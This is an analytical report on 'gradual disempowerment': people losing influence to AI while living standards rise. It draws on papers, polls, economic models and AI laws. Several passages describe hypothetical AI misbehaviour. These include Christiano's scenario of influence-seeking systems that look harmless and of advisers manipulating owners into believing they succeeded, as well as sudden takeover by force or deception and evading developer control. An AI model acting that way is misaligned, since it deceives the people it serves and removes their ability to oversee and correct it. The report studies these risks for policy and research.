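# Why losing influence to AI without suffering seems less urgent to publics and policymakers

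## What it means to lose influence without suffering

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. It can happen without a machine rebellion or a coup. Companies, ministries and households hand over work because AI does it better or more cheaply, and after enough of these decisions people have little say in how their societies run. Influence here means the ability to change what large institutions do. People can be treated well without having it, just as guests at a fine hotel live comfortably but have no vote on its budget.

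The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from a January 2025 paper of the same name by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh defines existential risks as potential outcomes that would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under that definition, an existential catastrophe can leave everyone alive.

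The more familiar worry is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems quickly seize control by force or deception. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could be pleasant for a long time. In the pleasant version, which this report calls comfortable disempowerment, living standards hold or rise while people control less and less. Its urgency is hard to judge because it is the version that least resembles an emergency.

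### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from the reassuring premise that large institutions such as economies and governments already serve human interests tolerably well. They also produce wars and pollution, but as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, humanity has so far grown in number, become richer and lived longer.

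Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to explicit control, which people exercise by voting and choosing what to buy. They attribute the rest to implicit alignment, meaning that institutions cannot function without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people reasonably able and willing to supply them. A government that wants tax revenue needs a population healthy and educated enough to earn it. An army needs soldiers who will follow orders. These dependencies work as safeguards, though nobody designed them for that purpose. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He credits this need for liberal democracy, arguing that countries that schooled their people and let them share in government outcompeted the rest in war and production.

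Once software can do the work of clerks, analysts and soldiers, an institution no longer needs people's cooperation and can keep running regardless of what they want. The explicit control people have through purchases and votes also weakens, though less visibly. People can steer an economy through purchases only in proportion to what they have to spend, and most get their spending money from wages. Votes count for less when officials do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. 80,000 Hours similarly imagines company directors who try to overrule their AI's strategy and watch the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better.

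AI systems also pursue targets harder than the people they replace. An editor told to raise viewing figures is held back somewhat by scruples and laziness. An AI system with neither will widen any existing gap between what raises the figures and what is good for viewers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can in this way amplify institutions' existing faults without introducing any hostile goal of its own.

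The paper's most pessimistic claim is that losses of influence in different areas reinforce each other, so people can't use one area to repair a failure in another. In the past they often could. When markets failed them, they often turned to the state, and when the state failed them, they used newspapers, churches and strikes. But economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture affects how people vote and what they buy. Firms whose income no longer depends on human workers could pay for lobbying and media that make further automation seem natural, and a public that finds it natural will not vote against it. The end point is an effectively irreversible loss of influence.

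People can lose influence to AI through reasonable decisions. A financial firm with AI trading systems beats its rivals, a politician with AI advisers wins elections, and competitors copy them. A firm or country that refuses is immediately worse off and barely changes the general direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts an earlier stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants rather than autonomous AI. If the assistants shift the teams' work away from human values, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, then important work drifts away from those values while people nominally still do it.

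The weak step in this argument is the inference that people who are not needed will not be served. Wiblin challenged Duvenaud on it, arguing that if people own the AI systems, the profits will go to people, who should end up richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that English landowners before the Industrial Revolution had land and political connections but still missed most of the new wealth, and that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He conceded that he had no conclusive account of how humans would fail to collect some small rent forever.

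The concession is right, because the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Landowners and kings lost out to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose out, control has to pass to AI systems, or to institutions that no person steers, and there is no clear historical case of that. The examples do support the narrower claim that legal title to a growing economy does not by itself preserve control over it. A similar outcome, in which a few owners keep control and everyone else loses theirs, requires fewer assumptions and would leave most people just as powerless.

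Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, pointing out that every feedback loop in the account makes matters worse and none slows the process down. Real societies notice what is happening, quarrel about it and organise. They can even react early, because people act on their interpretation of events, as when depositors believe a rumour and withdraw so much money that a solvent bank fails. This gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly to its end, though it does not show that resistance would win. How far the objection applies to disempowerment without suffering depends on whether people who are doing well will organise against a loss they mostly have to infer.

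### Richer, with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth and comfort but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. A relatively disempowered citizen might use excellent public services but be unable to change them by voting, and might watch excellent films made without human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues warn that apparent prosperity could hide this shift, and that humanity would have lost much of its potential even if living standards stayed the same.

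A calculation with invented numbers shows how people can gain and lose at once. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people direct all of it. Output then grows 50-fold while the share that people direct falls to 5%. The last column shows what happens if that share keeps falling and output stays the same.

| | At the start | After 50-fold growth | If the share falls further |
|---|---|---|---|
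| Total output | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that people direct | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| Amount that people direct | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| Amount that AI systems direct | 0 | 4,750 | 4,950 |

After the growth, people have 2.5 times as much as before and direct one twentieth of the whole. In general, if output has multiplied by g and people's share has fallen from 1 to s, they have g × s times what they started with, so they come out ahead as long as g is larger than 1/s. With 50-fold growth the share can fall all the way to 2% before people are, on average, poorer than at the start. (The average hides a lot. A handful of people might hold most of the 250.)

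For some goods, the share matters more than the amount. A growing economy can produce more food and medicine, but not much more land. If the price of land rises 50-fold, in step with total output, people with 2.5 times as much money can afford one twentieth of the land they could before. Influence over a law is rather like land, because rival groups compete for it and a bigger budget on one side cancels a bigger budget on the other.

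Economists have modelled roughly this outcome. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computers being able to do all economically valuable work. Growth then comes from expanding computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. Average wages are higher than before AGI, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero because the rest of the economy grows much faster.

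Comfort may also be temporary. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. If λg, the rate at which machines take over tasks, stays below (A − ρ − δ)/η, a quantity proportional to the economy's long-run savings rate, wages keep growing, and over part of that range faster automation makes them grow faster. If λg is above that quantity, the economy reaches a threshold after a finite time. Wages then collapse to A, which is what a unit of capital earns, and stay there, while labour's share of income goes to zero. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task, and the economy afterwards grows by 18% a year.

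At 18% a year, the 50-fold growth in the illustrative example would take about 24 years. Over that time, the amount that people direct would grow by nearly 4% a year, a rate most finance ministers would welcome, while their share would shrink by about 12% a year. People who own capital or receive public transfers could stay comfortable even if wages collapsed. Their comfort would then depend on property rights and politics, and they would have no contribution of their own to bargain with.

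Duvenaud describes a similar course in two phases. He thinks the short run probably looks very good for the average person, as services improve and nearly everything gets cheaper. People may enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy keeps growing. The frightening phase comes after that economy has doubled enough times that some basic resource, such as land or power, becomes scarce again and people have to compete for it. By then an acre that supports a few families could instead support computing for millions of digital minds, and whoever runs the government may see the families as selfish. He suspects people might lose the competition for political power before they lose the competition for land. The shift from the first phase to the second corresponds to moving from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one.

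The permanence of the loss matters as well as its size. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, speak of permanent human disempowerment only when humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of restoring it, which could happen while people survive and prosper materially. Letting AI make a decision does not meet that test if people can still replace the system or take the decision back. The usual term for a state of affairs that nobody can reverse in practice is lock-in, and a comfortable society could reach it without any identifiable event marking the change.

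### Whimpers, collapses and takeovers

Before the idea had its present name, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described it in *What failure looks like* as a catastrophe he called "going out with a whimper", in which machine learning becomes much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. For example, reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than whether someone has a good life, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than effective control over resources. In his story, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Christiano expected people to actually get richer for a while. He also expected the system to pursue the appearance of prosperity as one of its measurable goals, so there might never be a point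 at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the second half of his essay, "going out with a bang", AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful and look harmless until society depends on them too heavily to recover if many fail together. A shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, then sets off a cascade of failures. The whimper can lead to the bang because the systems gain their position by being helpful.

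Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risk. The decisive kind is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or cripples its prospects. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible. The decline is gradual, but it harms people along the way and ends in collapse. Comfortable disempowerment can happen without mounting harms or a triggering event, so evidence about how publics respond to accumulating damage may not apply well to it.

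Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment also differ in what would prevent them. A takeover requires AI systems that act against their operators, so reliably making AI follow its operators' wishes would remove most of that danger. Gradual disempowerment can happen even with obedient systems, because the pressure comes from competition among the firms and states that give the orders. But both could happen in the same future. Duvenaud, who has worked on the standard takeover problem at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the world will most likely get some way along the gradual path and then either fail to align its AI or suffer a much faster takeover. A country that had already automated its army, police and civil service would presumably be easier to take over.

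### Importance, urgency and salience

Someone who calls comfortable disempowerment "less urgent" than a takeover may mean that it is less important, less urgent in the strict sense, or less salient. Importance is how much the world would lose if the risk came about, multiplied by the probability that it does. Urgency is how much the world loses by acting later instead of now. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, which differs from how worried they say they are when asked. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal but not think about it when she votes.

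Urgency depends on how soon the chances to prevent a harm run out, which is easy to confuse with how soon the harm arrives. If a harm is due in 50 years, and an effort to prevent it has a 60% chance of success if it begins today but a 40% chance if it begins in ten years (again, invented numbers), the expected loss from waiting is a fifth of everything at stake, even though nobody will feel the harm for decades. If the chance is 60% either way, waiting ten years causes no expected loss, however terrible the harm.

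80,000 Hours lists several reasons for thinking that gradual disempowerment is not very pressing, and they raise different kinds of doubt. One is that a future in which benevolent AI manages a happy society might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives, which is a doubt about importance (L). Another is that AI that is not scheming might be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, which is a doubt about probability (p). A third is that advanced AI will help people solve the problem later. This can be a doubt about urgency alone, and a person who holds it may still accept that the stakes are enormous. The last is that there may be no good solutions, which is a doubt about what money and effort could achieve.

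Comfort could affect how important, urgent or salient a loss of influence is. People disagree about whether a comfortable loss of influence is bad at all, partly because their values differ. How much time there is to respond depends on how quickly options close while life is still good. Neither question has much to do with how AI ranks among public concerns. A poll in which voters rank AI below the cost of living measures salience, so a funder would be mistaken to infer importance or urgency from it.

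## How to tell how urgent publics and governments think it is

When pollsters ask about AI directly, most people say they are worried, and large majorities want their government to act. But few people mention AI when asked to name the biggest problems facing their country, and this is usually cited as evidence that the public is relaxed about losing influence to it. Both findings are sound, but either one alone is misleading. The public is not complacent, though its worry has mostly not led to political pressure.

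*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains part of the discrepancy. What people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. The review's database contains about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the vast majority of its public-opinion questions are about what people think. Researchers therefore know much more about people's opinions on AI than about how strongly they hold them or whether they would act on them.

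### Worry, probability and rank

Stated worry is high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A respondent who has hardly thought about the subject can easily choose "somewhat", so the 38%, though still a large share, is probably a better estimate of how many people are really alarmed.

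A poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran in the same month gives a similar impression. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults thought so, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only around half said this of promoting innovation. These answers show what people want from AI policy but not how much it matters to them compared with hospitals or rents, because a respondent can call every goal on the list very important.

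Some question formats produce even higher numbers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 84% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, while 7% disagreed. But many people will agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, and this one combined a claim about the risk with a call for action. Someone who wanted Congress to act just in case could agree without thinking the risk especially serious. Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. In the same survey, 57% of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area when the other choice was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% did when the other choice was a data centre with safety rules, although the ban was worded identically.

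Pollsters can also ask how likely people think a disaster is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine *The Argument* from around the beginning of June 2026. 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

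By these figures, people who told the pollster that AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue. If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then about 2% both think it likely and rank AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction. About 4% of all voters rank AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, which is roughly 5% of the remaining 73%. Because the figures are rounded, the actual difference could be close to zero.

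The "don't care" in Jain's title goes too far, since a voter can care about AI and still worry more about two other issues. Some respondents who call extinction likely may have a considered estimate in mind, while others may only mean that AI makes them uneasy. If the second group is large, the poll overstates how many people believe in the danger and makes their priorities look stranger than they are.

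European publics rank AI low as well. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a figure the paper takes from several polls, including Seismic's own.

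AI may rank low partly because people count their worries about it under other headings. A mother who fears that AI will keep her son out of work may well answer "unemployment" when a pollster asks what troubles her. According to the press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, the full report on the survey, people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. In a Swedish follow-up by the think tank Futurion (2026), respondents named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to worsen both. They were also pessimistic about its effect on elections and on trust in democracy, which is closer to a worry about influence than anything in the American rankings. A low rank for "AI" therefore understates public concern about its effects.

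There is also evidence that AI's ranking is changing, or at least that it depends on the question. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey, published in 2026, in which the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. That is far more than the 6% mentioned earlier. The countries differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. A voter who can name only two issues will leave AI out unless it matters more to her today than nearly everything else. When asked about the next five years, she can include problems that she expects but doesn't yet have.

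The two-issue question is more useful for predicting how much political support to count on at the next election, but the five-year question may be better for the election after that. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

### What people do about it

There is less evidence about what people do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after prominent scientists and executives had signed public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots. Search traffic is a crude measure, but people search without a pollster first raising the subject.

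Support for policies lies between opinion and action. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When offered four options for the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred slowing down. These are strong preferences, and respondents knew the policies could slow development, but they didn't have to give up a service they used or vote against a candidate they otherwise liked.

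Voters who want to act on AI also have no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% trust the Republicans more, while 39% trust neither party to do a good job. Low activity on AI could therefore reflect a lack of outlets as much as a lack of concern. The polls can't separate the two, so an organisation that assumes people don't care may be giving up on supporters who lack a way to act.

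### Extinction ranks low as well

These results don't show that people care less about slow, comfortable losses than about sudden catastrophe, because sudden catastrophe doesn't rank high either. The 6% who put AI in their top two issues include everyone who did so because they fear extinction. If the public underestimates how urgent gradual disempowerment is, it underestimates the urgency of extinction from AI in much the same way.

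The best evidence on what does worry people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom tested whether warnings about the end of humanity draw attention away from harms that AI causes today. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about present harms than about future catastrophe. A University of Zurich summary of the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, gives biased AI decisions and job losses as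 examples of the problems that worried them more.

The experiments varied what people read, so they are good evidence on distraction. The comparison between present and future harms is less controlled. Job losses and biased decisions are also easier to picture than extinction, and many people think they are more likely, so the gap can't be attributed to distance in time alone. None of the headlines described a slow loss of influence, so the study doesn't show where participants would have placed it.

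Other surveys show the same ordering. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, but only 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The question covered all technology, so some of the 41% may have had nuclear weapons in mind. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reports that voters leaned towards the economy when asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. In the poll that Jain presents, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

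Losses of privacy and a worsening supply of information build up over years, with no single disaster, and most people live comfortably through them. Yet in the YouGov results, twice as many Americans worry about these harms as about the end of the human race. This suggests that slowness alone doesn't make people indifferent. Public concern seems to depend more on whether people can already see a harm or have to imagine it than on whether it is slow or sudden.

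Comfortable disempowerment would still rank low in urgency on this account. People can see some of its early stages, such as automated hiring or social media feeds chosen by software. But the most important part, an irreversible loss of influence, is in the future and has no everyday example. The social effects of AI that people rank high, especially unemployment, are often the ones that hurt. If incomes hold up, voters would not experience the harm they would otherwise have organised around.

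The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an initial survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In a second survey, 31.2% disagreed. The researchers also asked respondents in the second survey to explain their answers in their own words, and sorted the reasons for disagreeing into themes.

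| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% | 2% |

Many of those who said other problems mattered more were objecting to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war, which they thought excessive. Some of them might still have supported action on AI. Others mentioned climate change, which they could already see happening. Some of the disagreement that the researchers analysed therefore came from the wording of the statement.

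The "not yet" answers are the most useful for judging urgency. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents reasoned that because AI could not cause extinction today, nobody needed to worry about it today. That follows only if there will be time to respond later, which the respondents may have assumed without saying so. Some of their evidence is also out of date. One respondent doubted that AI was close to being dangerous because Siri could not reliably take dictation. A new survey would probably find fewer people saying that AI is too weak to matter, though they might now have other reasons not to worry.

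These reasons apply unevenly to gradual disempowerment. Someone can deny that AI will cause extinction and still worry about gradual disempowerment, because everybody survives in that scenario. Believing that programmers will stay in control doesn't rule it out either, since obedient systems can also cause it. But the preference for more immediate problems probably reduces concern about gradual disempowerment at least as much as concern about extinction.

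In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction from AI was growing. By September 2026, it had clearly grown among American liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. A widening political divide could make AI a more prominent issue while making agreement on it harder.

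### The question nobody has asked

No published poll appears to isolate views on comfortable disempowerment. To do that, a pollster would have to describe both the comfort and the loss of influence, then ask respondents how bad or urgent they think the combination is.

The closest measure of public concern about this is a study of 403 Americans in October 2025, which Travis M. describes in *What's scaring people about AI?* for the website Clearer Thinking. Participants read descriptions of 16 possible problems with AI in random order and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. The seventh-highest concern was ceding more and more control to AIs, described as leaving humans with less agency and less control over decisions and the future.

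Ceding control ranked seventh of 16 concerns, but its exact rank means little. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and the suffering of AI systems ranked clearly last. The average scores of the 12 concerns in between, including ceding control, were so close that another sample could easily have ordered them differently. Ceding control averaged above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned". Americans therefore seem to find the idea, when someone explains it to them, about as worrying as job losses, autonomous weapons or a concentration of power in a few companies. This is weak evidence against the view that people don't care about losing control slowly.

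It doesn't settle the matter, because the description didn't mention living standards. Participants who imagined ceding control may have pictured AI systems treating them badly. They also rated the problem just after reading about it, so their ratings show how worrying they find it on reflection, not how often they think about it. At the start of the study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. People may agree that a loss of control is serious but expect it to affect the country and leave their own lives much the same.

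Other polls are worded in a way that leaves out losing influence to AI without suffering. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Comfortable disempowerment fits neither answer, since it can happen without any person intending harm or any AI agent attacking anyone. The choice that the Foundation for American Innovation describes has a similar problem, because gradual disempowerment works partly through the economy and ends with AI out of human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is again a worry about injury rather than lost influence.

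Researchers could fill this gap with a small experiment. They could give random groups of people descriptions of the same loss of influence, varying only whether living standards rise or fall and whether the change takes three years or 30. Comparing how urgent each group finds the problem would show how much comfort and slowness each reduce the sense of urgency, and whether they have more effect together than separately. For now, people who say that the public finds comfortable disempowerment less urgent than a takeover are inferring it from questions about other things.

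Most people have probably never heard of gradual disempowerment, which makes the missing polls less surprising. On 19 October 2026, nearly two years after the paper that named the idea, CBS News ran a long article on it titled *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The article suggests that a large news organisation now thinks the topic can interest a general audience. It is weaker evidence of spontaneous demand, because its reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. People who don't mention gradual disempowerment in open-ended polls may not know about it.

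### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters rank an issue low, elites and institutions largely decide policy. Governments' own view of the risk therefore matters a great deal, and opinion polls are poor evidence of it. Speeches are not much better. For example, Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, but that is weak evidence of which dangers his government takes seriously. Legal definitions are better evidence, because legislators have to specify which outcomes AI developers must guard against.

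California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful AI models, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

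- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Comfortable disempowerment meets none of these conditions. Nobody dies, property may gain value, and the change happens through millions of lawful decisions rather than a single incident. Users can keep control of their AI systems throughout. The act separately requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model, but only when it causes death or bodily injury.

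New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought its definition largely into line with California's, including the 50-person threshold and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. A loss of influence without deaths or damage would therefore also fall outside the New York law.

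The European Union's AI Act is broader. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost. The act's preamble also mentions negative effects on democratic processes. A lawyer could plausibly argue that a population's loss of influence over its government is a negative effect on society as a whole.

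The word "specific" would be the harder part of that argument, because gradual disempowerment comes from many companies and public bodies adopting many models, and a developer could reply that its own model contributes very little. The act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also concentrates on narrower dangers. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In the code, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A society could depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous, even if humans could still reliably direct, modify and shut down each model.

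Applying the definitions to four invented cases shows which features of comfortable disempowerment put it outside the law.

| Case | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer and causes $2 billion in damage in one incident | Covered | Covered |
| AI systems take over a country in a week and injure nobody | Covered only if the loss of property exceeds $1 billion | Covered as loss of control |
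| AI failures kill thousands of people over ten years, a few at a time | Not covered | Probably covered by the general definition |
| People lose influence over decades while living standards rise | Not covered | Arguably covered by the general definition |

The laws in the two American states exclude cases that develop slowly, even deadly ones (third row), and cases without physical or financial harm, even sudden ones (second row). Comfortable disempowerment is slow and causes neither kind of harm, so it would still be excluded if the threshold were lowered from 50 deaths to five. The European law is worded generally enough that it could cover comfortable disempowerment, but developers have little reason to look for it unless regulators say they should.

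These statutes are limited evidence of how urgent governments think the risk is. Legislators wrote them to regulate a few AI developers, and chose harms that a developer could foresee and a court could measure. Governments have other laws for jobs, monopolies and elections, and one worried about its citizens' influence might reasonably start with those. Still, under the statutes' definitions, a developer can comply fully with the main American laws on catastrophic AI risk without considering whether its products are making people less influential.

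The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of independent experts and backed by some 30 governments, comes closer to the subject. Its first edition, in January 2025, distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, because the decisions are too fast or complicated to follow or because people trust the systems too much. This fairly describes one route to gradual disempowerment. But most of the evidence the report then reviewed was about AI capabilities that could help a system undermine control, such as deception.

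The second edition, published in February 2026, treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction and discusses human autonomy in a separate section, next to AI's effects on the labour market. The autonomy section is mainly about individuals. It covers whether relying on AI weakens people's critical thinking, whether they accept its mistakes too readily, and whether AI companions make some users dependent. These effects could well contribute to a loss of influence, since people who have stopped checking AI's decisions are poorly placed to contest them. But people can also lose influence while keeping their personal autonomy. A citizen may reason well without AI, reject its bad advice and not depend on AI companions, yet still be unable to change anything her government does.

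## Why comfort lowers alarm

Research on how people judge wrongs and dangers suggests several reasons why people who lose influence to AI but still live well would feel little alarm. Most of this research concerns other subjects, such as nuclear power, food preservatives and everyday moral offences, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Fewer studies examine AI directly, and their findings fit this explanation less neatly, because people who hear about AI's benefits still notice a loss of control.

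### Harm without a culprit or a victim

People most readily condemn acts in which one person hurts another. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that the human mind abstracts the many acts people call immoral into a simple template of an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it. Schein and Gray (2018) give a fuller account in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*. They propose that people condemn an act more strongly the more it breaks a norm, provokes bad feelings and seems to involve an intentional agent damaging someone vulnerable. The first two are not enough for strong condemnation. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but they won't condemn him as strongly as they would a thief.

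In one demonstration, people who read that a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" judged that he did something immoral, even though "gished" is an invented word. They reacted to the structure of the event.

A sudden takeover fits this template well, since an AI system seizes power on purpose and people suffer as a result. Comfortable disempowerment has no clear culprit or victim, because it happens as thousands of managers buy software that works and people's incomes rise. Comfort explains only the lack of a clear victim. There would be no clear culprit even if everyone were getting poorer, because nobody coordinates the change.

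The effects could be political as well as emotional. Schein and Gray cite research in which people held their moral views with more conviction than their other views, were less willing to compromise on them, and were more ready to act on them. If people don't see a loss of influence as morally wrong, it has to compete for attention with hospitals and rents as an ordinary policy question.

But the theory is about moral condemnation, and people can be alarmed without condemning anyone, as when they flee a hurricane. The invented word also shows only that a culprit and a crying victim are enough to produce condemnation, not that people stay calm without them. Other psychologists dispute that harm underlies every moral judgement and find that perceived injustice matters too. If they are right, people could condemn a loss of influence as unfair even if it hurt nobody.

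Schein and Gray's template is also flexible enough for a corporation or government agency to be the agent and for future generations to be the victims. They also think the link between harm and wrongness runs in both directions, so people who already consider something wrong begin to see harm in it. A campaign that blamed AI companies for what they were doing to voters' grandchildren would fit the theory. The theory therefore predicts that outrage about AI will be slow to start, but it doesn't imply that it will never come.

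### Dread

People also judge danger partly by how it feels. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a paper on psychology and cancer prevention, distinguishes risk as feelings, which is fast and instinctive, from risk as analysis, which uses logic and evidence. People have to recognize the danger of comfortable disempowerment almost entirely through analysis.

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported the classic finding that feelings of dread do much to determine how risky people consider a hazard and whether they accept it, as *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) recounts. People tend to dread hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and beyond their control. Comfortable disempowerment is not deadly and has no single catastrophic moment, but it is a loss of control, so Slovic's work on other hazards doesn't settle how much dread it would cause.

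*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a German survey in which 1,100 people rated statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, and the results run from −100 to +100. Respondents saw the greatest personal risk in criminals misusing AI (+68), AI supervising private life (+67) and AI determining warfare (+66). Surveillance injures nobody directly and need not make anyone poorer, yet respondents rated it about as risky as AI in war. This fits the strong concern about privacy in American polls.

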